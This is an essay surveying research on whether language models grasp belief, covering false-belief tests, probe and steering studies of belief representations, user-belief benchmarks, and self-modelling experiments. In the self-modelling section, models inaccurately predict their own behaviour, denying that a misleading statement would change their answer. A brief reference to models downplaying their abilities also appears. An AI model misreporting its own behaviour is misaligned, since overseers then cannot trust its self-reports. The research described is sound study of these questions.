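The first study by Trott and colleagues found that GPT-3's probabilities could not fully account for people's answers. After the researchers controlled for GPT-3's log-odds, whether the character had watched the move still helped to predict what people would say. The later study got the same result for each of the 41 open-weight models. It concludes that the statistics of language could be enough to produce people's bias about "thinks", but not their sensitivity to what a character knows.

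The part of people's answers that the models don't account for may come from an innate ability, from dealing with other people, or from seeing and acting in the world. But the studies can only measure what particular models learned from text. The leading models of late 2026 might account for more, though the result would be hard to interpret because their training data is secret.

Children also pass false-belief tests after hearing far less language than models are trained on. By one estimate they hear 3 to 11 million words a year, or at most about 50 million by the age of four and a half, when many pass the Sally test. According to Kouwenhoven and colleagues, the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model needed at least 300 billion tokens, about 6,000 times as much, before its scores on the passages settled above chance. It had mastered a wide range of English grammar after 25 billion tokens.

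So these models probably do not learn about belief in the way children do. The comparison is weaker evidence that text cannot teach the concept at all, since a learner with no other source of information may need more text. In their first study, Trott and colleagues note that a larger network might learn the same thing from less text, and that the adult human cortex has roughly 850 times as many connections as GPT-3 has parameters. Rivière and colleagues conclude that text was not enough to give the models they tested a robust ability, and do not extend this conclusion to other models.

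Researchers could test whether a model learned from ordinary language or from the tests by controlling its training text. Kouwenhoven and colleagues propose training a model on carefully chosen text that contains no standard false-belief stories. If it still answered both kinds of passage correctly, it must have learned to do so from other writing about people, which is closer to a child's situation. If it failed where an otherwise identical model that was also trained on the stories succeeded, the stories would explain much of that success.

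Another approach, which Trott and colleagues take from the philosopher Halina's work on animals, is to vary what keeps a character from knowing. The character may have her eyes closed, stand behind a barrier or have her head turned away. These situations have little wording in common, so if a model treated them all alike, it would be hard to explain that by a plot it had learned. In the 192 passages, the character who doesn't know was always away when the object moved.

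## Whether models internally keep a character's belief apart from reality

Two programs can give the same answers about Sally even if one keeps a record of what each character saw and consults it, while the other names the object's original location whenever a character has been away and the question contains the word "thinks". To tell them apart by their answers, a tester needs a story that the two programs would answer differently. A researcher who can examine a model's activations can look for the record itself.

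Testing whether a model internally separates a character's belief from reality requires an open-weight model. Most of the results below come from models released in 2023 and 2024, which are far behind the leading models of late 2026.

### Probes and causal interventions

A language model processes text through a series of layers. Each layer updates a list of numbers for every token, and its attention heads bring in information from earlier tokens. By the later layers, the numbers at the word "cup" may reflect whatever the text has said about the cup so far.

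In *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2026) use an example from grammar to explain how to study a model's activations. A model that continues "The keys to the cabinet" with "are" instead of "is" seems to have registered that the subject is plural. To check, a researcher can collect activations from many sentences and train a probe, a simple classifier, to tell singular subjects from plural ones. If the probe also works on new sentences, the activations contain that information.

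However, the model may never use that information. Researchers can test this with a causal intervention, such as erasing the information about number while leaving the rest of the activations alone. If the model then starts to choose the wrong verb, it was relying on the erased information.

A probe for belief can easily pick up something else. If every mistaken character in a set of stories "does not see" an event, a probe could sort the stories perfectly by detecting the word "not".

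### Reading and steering a character's belief

Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024), in *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, avoided this problem in a study of Mistral-7B-Instruct, a model from 2023. In one story, Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a coworker swaps it for almond milk. Noor either sees the swap or doesn't. A statement about the pitcher's contents follows the story, and the probe has to classify whether Noor would believe it. She would accept "oat milk" and reject "almond milk" if she missed the swap, and do the reverse if she saw it. A probe that only detected the word "not" would be right half the time.

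The researchers trained probes on each attention head separately. Probes on many heads could detect whether the statement was true. Probes on most heads could not predict what Noor would think, but those on a group of heads in the middle layers were right more than 80% of the time. Probes on some heads could detect both Noor's belief and the truth. *From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds* (2025) reports similar heads in models that process images as well as text.

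Zhu and colleagues then pushed the activations of selected heads in the direction that the probes associated with a character's false belief. They did the same with a chat model of the same size that DeepSeek released in 2023. The questions offered two answers:

| Model | False belief | True belief | Both versions of a story right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, unaltered | 33% | 95% | 31% |
| Mistral-7B, steered | 66% | 85% | 58% |
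| DeepSeek-7B, unaltered | 47% | 73% | 37% |
| DeepSeek-7B, steered | 74% | 63% | 38% |

Pushing the same heads in random directions made almost no difference. The original push was the same whether or not Noor had seen the swap, so it could not have given the model that information. In Mistral, it seems to have offset a strong bias towards the real contents, so that more of the answers depended on what Noor saw. In DeepSeek's model, it mostly made the model answer "mistaken" more often for every character, and the share of stories where the model got both versions right hardly changed.

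### How a model looks up what a character knows

Zhu and colleagues showed that a model can contain information about a character's belief, but they did not show how the model works that belief out. Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, traced this process step by step, mainly in Meta's 2024 model Llama-3-70B-Instruct. In a typical story, Bob fills an opaque bottle with beer, Carla fills an opaque cup with coffee, and neither sees what the other does. The correct answer is "coffee" when the model is asked what Carla believes the cup contains, but the prompt tells it to answer "unknown" when asked what Bob believes the cup contains.

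According to Prakash and colleagues, the model answers the question about Carla like this:

1. It marks each character, container and drink by order of appearance. Bob is the first character and Carla the second, and coffee is the second drink.
2. At the word "coffee", it brings together the marks for Carla, the cup and the coffee.
3. When the question mentions Carla and the cup, it copies their marks to the end of the prompt, finds the place in the story with matching marks, and retrieves the mark "second drink".
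4. It uses that mark to go back to the word "coffee" and fetch it.

The researchers call each search a lookback. It works like a cloakroom, where the attendant pins half of a numbered ticket to a coat and gives the other half to its owner. When the owner returns, the attendant finds the coat by matching the numbers and doesn't need to remember whose it is.

The best evidence for this account comes from copying activations between two stories. In the second story, Carla comes before Bob and fills her cup with tea, so the answer is "tea" and tea is the first drink. The researchers ran the model on both stories and copied the activations at the end of the second prompt into the same position in the first. Copying them after layer 56 of the model's 80 layers changed the answer from "coffee" to "tea" in all 80 pairs tested. Copying them between layers 34 and 52 changed the answer to "beer". That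 is wrong for both stories, but it is the expected answer if the copied activations meant "first drink", because beer is the first drink in the first story.

Another set of stories states who can see whom. If Bob can observe Carla, he should know that the cup contains coffee. Prakash and colleagues found that the model makes a further mark at the sentence about who can see whom, and later uses the mark to retrieve information about the observed character. They tested this with a pair of stories in which Bob can't see Carla in one and can in the other. Copying activations from the second story into the first could change the answer from "unknown" to the drink:

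| Activations copied | Layers at which the answer changed |
|---|---|
| Only at the sentence about who can see whom | 10 to 23 |
| Only at the question and answer | After 31 |
| At both | After 10 |

Between layers 24 and 31, changing either place alone had no effect, but changing both did. This would be expected if the model were matching information in the two places, because changing only one stops them from matching. The researchers could not determine exactly what the model retrieves, though their early results suggest it is Carla's own mark.

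A model that works this way does more than follow a shallow cue. It resembles the program that records where each character last saw an object, except that it makes the records retrievable and retrieves one only when a question requires it. Prakash and colleagues also found the mechanism in two other models from 2024, Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct.

The stories Prakash and colleagues used are very simple. Each character fills a different container, so Bob is either right about the cup or has no idea, and nobody is mistaken. But the researchers report that the mechanism also appears with the set that includes Noor's story, where some characters are mistaken. The visibility stories also state who can observe whom, so the model doesn't have to work out what someone learns by looking, which GPT-4 had trouble with in 2023. The researchers studied only questions that the model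 had answered correctly, so their account does not explain its mistakes.

### The value slot

Steele, Wen and Han, in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (July 2026), studied a case that requires a model to hold two conflicting answers about the same cup: "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." A capable model completes "Anna thinks the cup is" with "blue" and "In fact the cup is" with "red". The researchers investigated where in the model the two answers separate. Their main experiments used versions of Qwen2.5 (2024), Mistral-7B (2023) and OLMo 2 7B (2024).

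Steele and colleagues first looked for the part of the activations that holds the colour. They used a program to search for eight dimensions, out of several thousand, that change the answer when copied from another text. If copying them from a text about a red cup turns "blue" into "red" and everything else stays the same, those dimensions hold the colour. The researchers call them the value slot.

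The text may state a character's belief, as it does for Anna, or the model may have to infer it. For example, if Anna paints the cup blue, Ben paints it red, and Carol sees only Anna paint it, Carol should think the cup is blue. In the base models, the slot that the program found using stated beliefs also controlled inferred beliefs, and the slot it found using inferred beliefs also controlled stated ones, with 74% to 97% of the usual effect.

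What a character saw mattered only when the models had to infer the character's belief. When the researchers changed the story so that Carol saw Ben instead of Anna, Qwen2.5-7B changed Carol's belief to match in 99% of cases, and Mistral-7B did so in 99.5%. Adding a sentence about what Anna could see had almost no effect on a belief that the text had already stated.

In a separate test that examined only the model's answers, not its internals, Steele and colleagues told GPT-4o mini, a 2024 model, that a character believed a cup was one colour and that someone then painted it another. When the character saw this happen, the model gave the new colour 91% of the time. When she didn't, it gave the old colour 84% of the time. A model that repeated the last colour mentioned would have given the new colour in both cases.

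The slot holds a colour, whether that colour is what Anna believes or what is true, so it does not separate belief from reality. A slot that the program found using questions about Anna's belief also changed the answers to questions about the real colour, with 89% to 95% of its usual effect in Qwen2.5 and Mistral. In OLMo 2, the figure was 89%, and it was 85% when the program found the slot using questions about the real colour and tested it on questions about Anna's belief.

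A probe trained on the activations of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct at the colour words perfectly classified whether a colour belonged to Anna's belief or to reality. This is unsurprising, because the words just before the colour differ. The information is present, but not in the part that controls the answer, so the probe alone would have given a different impression.

### The router

The models separate belief from reality at the end of the question, in what Steele and colleagues call a router. The researchers found it by taking a small part of the activations from a text about a different object in a different colour, such as one saying that someone believes a box is green. They copied this part into the last word of "The cup is", which the models usually complete with the real colour, red. The answer should become "green" if the copied part carries a colour, but "blue", the colour Anna believes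 the cup to be, if it carries an instruction to answer from the character's point of view.

Every model always answered with the equivalent of "blue". Copying from a text about reality into "Anna thinks the cup is" always produced the cup's real colour.

A search like this can find a part of the activations that has the desired effect when altered but that the model does not normally use. To rule this out, Steele and colleagues erased the routers without copying anything in. Erasing the router for belief cut OLMo 2's accuracy on Anna's belief from 95.6% to 0%, and erasing the router for reality cut its accuracy on the real colour from 100% to 2.2%. Erasing a random part of the same size had almost no effect. Using one router in place of the other had at most 28% of the effect, so the two are largely separate.

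In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a router found with "believes" also worked with "reckons" and "is convinced", so it does not just respond to one verb. By contrast, a response to one verb could explain the result of the experiment that steered a small OLMo 2 model with the difference between "thinks" and "goes to get".

### Recency, copying and size

These experiments would show little if the models had reached their answers by a shortcut, such as repeating the last colour they read in Carol's story. To test for this, Steele and colleagues varied whether the painter Carol saw went first or last and compared accuracy on the two orders. Qwen2.5-3B was right 87% of the time, but its accuracy differed by 28 percentage points between the orders, so it was partly relying on recency.

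A model could also answer correctly by copying the only colour in the text, so the main test items mention two. A model with 3 billion parameters scored 94% on a question about one character's view of another's belief when the text mentioned one colour, but 28% when it mentioned two. Some models also needed a few worked examples in the prompt to answer questions about reality correctly. These examples used different verbs and sentence patterns from the test so that the models could not succeed by imitating them.

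On Carol's story, three models with about 3 billion parameters failed, and three with about 7 billion passed whichever painter came last. The models came from five families, and only Qwen was tested at both sizes. Its smaller model reached 87% in either order after seeing four worked examples, so some of the difference between sizes lies in how well a model uses an ability without examples. The examples did not help the smaller model keep Anna's belief apart from the real colour.

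A model's size does not guarantee that it will succeed on harder stories. With worked examples, OLMo 2 7B was right about Anna's belief 90% of the time and about the real colour 97% of the time. But a model of the same family and size was nearly always wrong on Kouwenhoven and colleagues' false-belief passages that ended with an action. These passages require the model to work out a character's belief from a story and say what the character does. A model can have a router for belief without using it on such passages.

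### Looking for the parts responsible for belief

Other researchers damage parts of a model to find out which ones its performance depends on. In *Sensitivity Meets Sparsity*, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2025) altered as little as 0.001% of a model's parameters, choosing those that mattered most to false-belief tasks but excluding those that mattered most to ordinary text. Llama 3 8B, a 2024 base model, then averaged 49.0% on tasks from Kosinski's set, down from 61.7%. Altering random parameters had no such effect.

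Altering these parameters also made the models worse at copying out a passage, and most did worse on a general knowledge test, so the parameters are not specific to theory of mind. Wu and colleagues trace the damage to the way these models keep track of the positions of words. They found no equivalent parameters in Jamba 1.5 Mini, a 2024 model that handles word positions differently. They tried many settings for each model and reported the most damaging one, which makes the effect look larger.

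In the post-trained version of Llama 3 8B, the damage raised accuracy on false-belief stories about a mislabelled container from 87.5% to 96%. The overall score still fell, largely because the model did worse on the controls, more often treating characters as mistaken when they weren't. When someone had told the character what was inside, for example, accuracy fell from 89.5% to 66.5%.

Wang, Fang and colleagues (August 2026) report a more selective effect in *Mechanist*, which describes an AI system that designs and runs experiments on other models. One experiment used Pythia-1B, a small model from 2023, and simple facts about subjects such as colours and geography. The prompt states that James believes something false, for instance that the capital of France is Rome. The model then completes a sentence about what James thinks or about what the capital really is.

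| Change to Pythia-1B | Effect on questions about James's belief | Effect on questions about reality |
|---|---|---|
| One attention head in layer 4 switched off | 86% → 34% | Still 71% |
| Three heads in later layers switched off | Rose to 100% | 78% → 21% |

Neither change made the model much worse at predicting ordinary text, and switching off random heads had little effect. Wang and colleagues conclude that the model has separate heads for other people's beliefs and for its own. They also found that it could report James's belief after 2,000 of 143,000 training steps, but learned only gradually to answer about reality when his belief differed from it.

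A simpler explanation is that the model answers the question about James by copying from the prompt, which mentions only Rome. The head in layer 4 may do the copying, while the three later heads suppress it in favour of what the model learned in training. That would explain why accuracy on James's belief reached 100% without the later heads. But copying helps predict many kinds of text, so one might expect switching off a copying head to do more general damage. Replacing James with a misprinted poster would help test this explanation. If the model needed the same head to report what is printed on the poster, the head would not be specific to belief.

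Wang and colleagues also gave newer models a harder, multiple-choice test. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, both from 2026, were always or almost always right about reality, but reported the attributed belief correctly only 49% and 55% of the time, respectively. Nobody outside the companies can examine these models' activations, so the researchers couldn't check whether the models have similar heads.

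### How close this comes to the concept of belief

Steele and colleagues' results come close to showing what the deflationary reading requires, an understanding that things may not be as one believes them to be. The models must distinguish what people think from what is true, because they represent two incompatible colours for one cup, keep track of which colour Anna believes it is and which it really is, and use different internal parts to retrieve each.

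But the same parts seem to serve other purposes. A companion paper, *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (2026), extends the account to sentences about fiction, other times and what might have been. A model could use the same kind of mechanism to keep a blue cup in a novel apart from the red one on the table. To understand belief, a model also has to treat Anna's belief about the cup as an error, which the novel's description is not. It can keep the two colours apart without doing this.

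This generality is not decisive evidence against the models, because people may also use one ability to think about stories, the past and other minds, and they still have the concept of belief. The answer depends on what else a model does with the colour it attributes to Anna's belief. Steele and colleagues provide some evidence that models connect a belief with the events that would correct it, which is part of what the robust reading requires. The models usually change a character's belief when she sees the cup repainted and keep it when she doesn't. The evidence is limited to colours, and the text always states who saw what.

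The "reality" in these experiments is also just a sentence in the prompt. A model can accept that the cup is red because the prompt states it, and contrast this with what Anna thinks, without any idea that its own view could be wrong. The man who reaches for a coin and finds his pocket empty learns that his own view can be wrong. The questions that Pythia answered about reality come a little closer, because the model must supply the true answer from its training. They test whether the model keeps that answer, but not whether it would recognise a mistake in it.

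Steele and colleagues also studied beliefs about beliefs. When Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct answered what Anna thinks Ben thinks, it used the same value slot as for a single belief. The larger Qwen2.5-14B used a separate router for the nested question. These results are preliminary, and each comes from only one model. They suggest that a model can represent a belief about a belief by reusing simple parts, but a program with a ledger could do so too, by adding an entry for what Anna thinks Ben thinks.

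### Whether internal findings can stand on their own

In *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, Friedman and Duede (2026) doubt that looking inside a model can establish what mental states it has. Researchers usually list the features of a belief, find an internal state that has them, and conclude that the state is a belief. Friedman and Duede object that other states can have the same features. For example, a probe that seems to detect what a model takes to be true might instead be detecting what experts widely believe, since the two are the same in most test sentences.

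Friedman and Duede's main example of a state that could be mistaken for belief is acceptance. A lawyer may accept that her client is innocent, and reason and act accordingly in court, without believing it. Similarly, a model's internal state could guide its answers, apply to many subjects and fit with its other states, and still be an acceptance. Philosophers distinguish belief, which responds to evidence and stays much the same across settings, from acceptance, which depends on what is at stake. The lawyer, for example, would not bet her savings on her client's innocence. Friedman and Duede think that current probes are too coarse to detect this difference, and that researchers need to observe a model's behaviour across many settings.

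Friedman and Duede draw a parallel with a 2017 argument by the neuroscientist John Krakauer and his colleagues. Someone who studied an ostrich feather in isolation would never discover that birds fly, and would not know what to look for in its structure. Likewise, researchers need to know what a system does before they can say what its parts are for. Friedman and Duede do not reject research on models' internal workings, but think behaviour should guide it.

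The studies of characters' beliefs partly meet this demand. Steele and colleagues checked that their models answered correctly for the right reasons before examining their internals, and Prakash and colleagues predicted a behaviour, the answer "beer". Behavioural evidence also has limits, since it may not show whether a model has one general theory of how people act or many narrow ones.

Millière and Buckner suggest a way to combine the two. A state that represents something must be able to misrepresent it, and researchers can test for this when a model makes a mistake. Suppose a model says Carol thinks the cup is red, although she saw only the blue paint. If its activations record that Carol saw Ben, and correcting this record makes the model answer "blue", the original answer came from a false representation of what she saw. If the record was correct, the error arose elsewhere, perhaps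 in the router.

Friedman and Duede's worry about acceptance also applies to characters. Steele and colleagues say their items do not test whether a model can predict actions from beliefs. The items therefore can't distinguish a router for what Anna believes from one for what she says or pretends. Suppose Anna needs paint to cover a scratch on the red cup. She will buy blue paint if she believes the cup is blue, but red if she is only pretending that it is blue. A model that understood belief would predict these different purchases, and erasing its router for belief should change its prediction only when she is mistaken.

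## Whether models grasp that a user's beliefs and their own can be false

In false-belief tasks, models answer questions about characters such as Sally, but Davidson's condition is about a believer's own beliefs, such as the man's belief about the coin in his pocket. Some researchers have tested something closer to this condition by asking models what the user believes, or what the models themselves know.

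### When the user is mistaken

Suzgun, Gur and colleagues (2024) argued in *Belief in the Machine* that research on theory of mind had overlooked the more basic question of whether models can distinguish facts, beliefs and knowledge. In 2025 they published results for 24 models on KaBLE, a set of 13,000 questions. Dolan (2025) explains in *Scientists just uncovered a major limitation in how AI models understand truth* that they started from 1,000 sentences on ten subjects. Half were facts they had checked against sources such as Britannica and NASA, and half were the same kind of statement with a key detail changed to make it false.

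In one task, the user says "I believe that" followed by one of these sentences, then asks "Do I believe that" followed by the same sentence. The model can answer yes, no or undeterminable. The right answer is always yes, because the user has just said so.

GPT-4o, from May 2024, was right 98.2% of the time when the sentence was true, but 64.4% when it was false. DeepSeek R1, from January 2025, fell from over 90% to 14.4%. James Zou, the senior researcher, gives an example in Stanford's *Why AI still struggles to tell fact from belief* (2025). He tells ChatGPT that he believes people use only 10% of their brains, then asks what fraction he believes they use. ChatGPT explains that the idea is a myth instead of answering.

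The models did much better when the belief was someone else's, as in "Mary believes that". The publisher's press release, Nature Asia's *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025), reports how much less often the models acknowledged false beliefs than true ones:

| Whose belief | Models released before GPT-4o | GPT-4o and later models |
|---|---|---|
| The user's | 38.6% less often | 34.3% less often |
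| Someone else's | 15.5% less often | 1.6% less often |

According to Dolan, the newer models recognised 95% of other people's false beliefs and 62.6% of the user's.

The newer models had almost stopped making the mistake about Mary but still made it about users, so the cause probably lies in how they respond to users, not in a missing concept of belief. A model that could not make sense of anyone believing something false should fail with Mary too. However, the high scores on the questions about Mary are weak evidence that the models have the concept. If the right answer was always yes for her as well, a model could get it by agreeing with the sentence it had just read.

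### Correcting the user instead of answering

Developers train chatbots to give accurate information, so a model may answer "Do I believe that?" as if it were "Is that true?" Dolan reports that the researchers suspect this kind of training is the cause.

The question is also odd, because people seldom say they believe something and then ask a friend whether they believe it, unless they want the friend to challenge the belief. Asking "Do I really believe that?" sounds more like a request for such a challenge, and it lowered the accuracy of Llama 3.3 70B (2024) on false beliefs from 94.2% to 63.6%. Dolan suggests that such sensitivity to wording may be a sign of superficial pattern matching, but a person might also hear "really" as an invitation to disagree. Psychologists have a similar dispute about children, who may fail true-belief controls because the question makes them suspect a trick.

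Nguyen and Salim (2026), in *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts*, tested this explanation on ten open-weight models from the Llama 3 (2024), Gemma 3 (2025) and Qwen 3.5 (2026) families. They used KaBLE's sentences both with "believe" and with 17 other expressions in its place. With "believe", accuracy was 28 percentage points lower on false claims than on true ones. The gap grew to 50 points with "vaguely remember", but with "seriously doubt" accuracy was 14 points lower on true claims than on false ones.

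One would expect the reversal from a model that checks facts, because it would answer no when a user seriously doubts something true. But the reversal would also occur if models did not accept that users can be wrong, since doubting a truth is a mistake too. The results on confidence fit this second explanation less well. When users said they were 80% confident of something false, the five largest models usually confirmed that they were. When users said they were 100% confident, accuracy on false claims fell by 18 to 48 points, depending on the model.

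The models' written reasoning points to fact-checking more directly. About 43% of the samples mainly checked whether the claim was true, and when it was false, these led to the right answer only 25.1% of the time. The other samples did so 75.8% of the time. To find out whether fact-checking caused the errors, Nguyen and Salim added an instruction that either required it or forbade it. These are the average scores on false claims:

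| What the user says | No added instruction | Fact-checking required | Fact-checking forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I believe", "think", "suppose" or "am certain" | 48.3% | 37.2% | 80.7% |
| "I am 80% confident" | 57.0% | 36.0% | 81.5% |
| "I vaguely remember" | 33.4% | 25.0% | 62.0% |
| "I seriously doubt" | 69.1% | 61.2% | 80.6% |

Nguyen and Salim conclude that the models can report a user's false belief but confuse this with checking whether the belief is true. But the right answer was yes every time, so a model that responded to the instruction by agreeing with everything would improve just as much. Questions such as "I believe X. Do I not believe X?" would rule this out, but Nguyen and Salim left them for later work.

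Another experiment did control for agreement. It reduced how much a model's answer drew on the claim itself, which raised Llama 3.1 8B's (2024) accuracy on users' false beliefs from 59% to 71%. The model had not just started saying yes, because its accuracy fell only from 83% to 80% when it was asked whether the same false claims were true. The other nine models improved less or not at all.

Nguyen and Salim did not test the leading commercial models. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 often misreported stated false beliefs, but they give one score per model and do not separate users' beliefs from other people's. It is therefore unclear whether the best models of late 2026 still treat the two differently.

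A model that tells Zou his belief is a myth has at least treated the belief as something that can be false, but it fails to keep attributing the belief to him after rejecting it. The robust concept of belief requires both. A tutor who lacked either ability could not work out which misunderstanding led a student to a wrong answer.

### What the child thought was in the tube

Psychologists test whether children can recognise their own false beliefs by asking the crayon-box question, which is what the child thought was inside before seeing the contents. In a common version, a tube of Smarties, a brand of chocolate sweets, turns out to hold pencils. Many three-year-olds then say they had thought it held pencils, though they answered "Smarties" when first asked. Most four- and five-year-olds answer correctly.

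*Hybrid-Logical Reasoning in False-Belief Tasks* (2013) sets out the reasoning behind a right answer. A child called Peter imagines himself back at the time of the first question, remembers working out from the tube that it held Smarties, and concludes that he believed this. If he instead imagines being another person who has not looked inside, the same steps give the right answer about that person. This would help to explain why Wellman and colleagues found the two questions about equally hard for children.

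The test is hard to adapt for a model because a conversation keeps a written record. If the model has already answered "Smarties", it can copy the word. If it hasn't, it can read the answer off the label. It could do either without understanding that it had been wrong.

*Large language models are able to downplay their cognitive abilities* describes a version of the false-belief test in which the model plays a child. A parent offers the child a candy box that turns out to hold pencils, so the mistaken belief is the child's own rather than a story character's. But a model that plays a three-year-old well should get the question wrong. Its answer shows how it thinks a small child would respond, and is little evidence of how it regards its own mistakes.

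Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, run a model many times to see what it does, then separately ask it what it would do. In one example, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro correctly answered a maths problem with 623. After the researchers added a short misleading statement, GPT-5.5 answered 622 in nine of ten runs and Gemini in all ten. Yet when shown the statement and asked whether it would change their answer, both models said no.

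A model whose answer changes in only 5% of cases can score 95% on such questions by always predicting no change. Zeng and colleagues therefore measure how much a model improves on the best simple rule of this kind. The current models they tested did somewhat better than the rule but were far from perfect. Training helped, though apparently not by giving the models special access to how they reach their answers.

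The maths example is a striking failure to foresee an error, but people also misjudge how they would behave. Someone who reads a misleading statement, along with a warning that it might change her answer, may well say it wouldn't fool her. She can still know that she makes mistakes. The deflationary concept requires only this general understanding, so a model could have the concept and still do badly on these questions.

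### Knowing that one's information may be out of date

A simpler sign of this understanding is checking something that might have changed. Ackerman tested this with a text-based game in *Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling* (March 2026). The model and a teammate, B, play against C and D. They are in a room with a bag, a box and a basket, and people come and go and move things. At the end of each story, the model learns which player will have to name the contents of one container. A right answer earns that player's team a point. Beforehand, the model may ask another player what the container holds, tell another player what it holds, or pass. There is a half-point penalty for asking or telling.

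Suppose that C puts an apple in the box, the model's player leaves while the others stay, and the model will have to say what is in the box. Someone may have moved the apple, so the model should ask B. If its player stays, the model should pass. A model that always asked or always passed would score 50%. Other stories test whether the model tells B about a change that B has missed.

Ackerman tested 28 models released since May 2024 and ten people. The people did well on every kind of story. Without writing out any reasoning, no model did notably better than chance on the stories about its own knowledge. Seven of the more capable models averaged 53.2% on these stories, but 89.3% on stories about what B knew. With reasoning, several recent models matched people on both kinds of story. In the apple story, for example, GPT-5 (August 2025) chose to pass when it didn't reason first. With reasoning,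 it noted that the players still in the room could have moved the apple, and asked B.

The scoring makes some of the failures easier to excuse. Let p be the probability that the apple is still in the box. A model that passes and answers "apple" can expect

p × 1 = p points,

while a model that asks B and gets the truth earns

1 − 0.5 = 0.5 points.

Asking is worthwhile only if the model puts the probability that the apple has not moved below one half. A model that thought the apple had probably not moved would be right not to ask, even if it understood that it might be mistaken.

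Ackerman also put the question directly, which avoids this problem. The models read the same stories and answered, in one word, whether they knew for certain what the container held, whether B did, or what B believed it held:

| Model, answering without reasoning | Whether it knows | Whether B knows | What B falsely believes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (2024) | 62.5% | 96.7% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (2025) | 50.0% | 100% | 100% |
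| DeepSeek V3.1 (2025) | 74.2% | 81.7% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 chat (2025) | 52.5% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3 Flash (2025) | 77.5% | 93.3% | 98.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (2026) | 52.5% | 98.3% | 100% |

The last column tests essentially the same thing as the Sally question, and the models almost never got it wrong. Three of them did no better than chance on questions about their own knowledge. They could have passed many ordinary false-belief tests without this failure showing.

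Ackerman concludes that models without reasoning have a specific difficulty in seeing themselves as players who can miss things. He notes that children develop a similar ability only after five. But the two kinds of story also differ in what they describe. When B has missed a change, the story describes the change, because the model's player saw it. When the model's player is outside, the story leaves out what happens in the room, so the model has to consider events it has not read about. To separate these explanations, one could send B and the model's player out together and ask whether B knows for certain. If the models failed that question too, their difficulty would be with unmentioned events rather than with seeing that they themselves can miss things.

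In another version, Ackerman replaced the story with a list of what each player knew or believed. The model's own entry listed what was in the container when its player left and included a reminder that things can happen while a player is away. Six of the seven models then asked or passed correctly every time, while DeepSeek V3.1 fell from 60% to 43.3%. So most of these models could act on the possibility that their information was out of date once the prompt stated it, much as Claude 3.5 Sonnet could predict what Mary would do once the prompt included her ignorance of the mould.

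### Whether "I was wrong" is an admission

Chatbots readily say they were wrong. Davidson would count this as a sign of the concept of belief only if it expressed what he calls surprise, the discovery that one's earlier belief was false. A model might instead have learned that admissions of error usually follow an objection.

Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026) found in *Assertion and Belief* that models can learn a great deal about how people talk about belief without applying it to speakers. They used a puzzle that the philosopher G. E. Moore described. "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is" may be true, since it often rains without a person knowing, but nobody can sensibly assert it. The past-tense version, "It was raining, but I didn't believe that it was", is an ordinary admission of error. Someone who knows that her beliefs can be false should see why she can say the past-tense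 sentence but not the present-tense one.

The researchers tested 11 open-weight models from the Qwen3.5, K2-Horizon and Gemma 4 families, and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5. Like people, the models generally judged Moore's sentence worse than an ordinary one but better than a contradiction. Rewording the sentence did not make them accept it more often. When the speaker was reading the first half from a worksheet, their acceptance rate rose by 53 percentage points with reasoning and 40 without. The models were therefore responding to more than a fixed string of words.

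Zheng and colleagues then checked whether the models were thinking about the speaker. A woman might, for example, have seen proof that a glass walkway is safe but be unable to shake the belief that it isn't. When the models had to choose what such a person could say, they chose only that the walkway is unsafe, yet they included her when judging who might say "The walkway is safe, but I don't believe it is". Reasoning made such mismatches more common, and the Qwen models and Haiku mentioned Moore by name in more than 89% of their written reasoning. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models had learned a fact about sentences rather than what an assertion requires of a speaker. The result does not prove that the models lack this understanding, since a philosophy student might also recall the rule instead of working it out. But it does mean that a model can use sentences about belief correctly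 without that understanding.

A researcher could test a model's admission of error by inserting a wrong answer into the record of a conversation as if the model had given it, choosing one that the model never gives in a hundred separate runs. If the user objects and the model replies that it had misread the question, it is explaining a mistake that it did not make. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) reports a similar control. Researchers altered models' activations to insert a concept, and the models often reported detecting it. But when asked about another, fictional model, they often reported detecting a concept in it too, although they had no evidence about it.

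An apology for a planted answer would not settle whether a model grasps that its own beliefs can be false, because a person who found a wrong answer in her own handwriting might also apologise. The model's explanation of the error is more revealing because a researcher can test it. If the model says that it went wrong because it read 3/4 as 3 April, the researcher can write out "4 March" and run the problem again. If the error remains, the explanation was probably plausible but not the real cause.

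A further test would check whether a model can tell its own mistake from a change in the world. Suppose a model organising a delivery reads a stock list, tells the client that there are 40 crates, and books two vans. It later finds that there are 60. In one version of the test, there were 60 all along and the model misread the list. In the other, 20 more crates have arrived since. The model needs a third van either way, and even a spreadsheet would make that correction, but the model's earlier belief was false only if it misread the list. A model that recognises this should, in the first case, tell the client that the original figure was wrong and recheck anything else it took from the list. In the second case, it should say that the figure was right at the time and leave the rest alone. The researcher should not mention mistakes or ask for an apology, so that the model has to draw the distinction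 itself.
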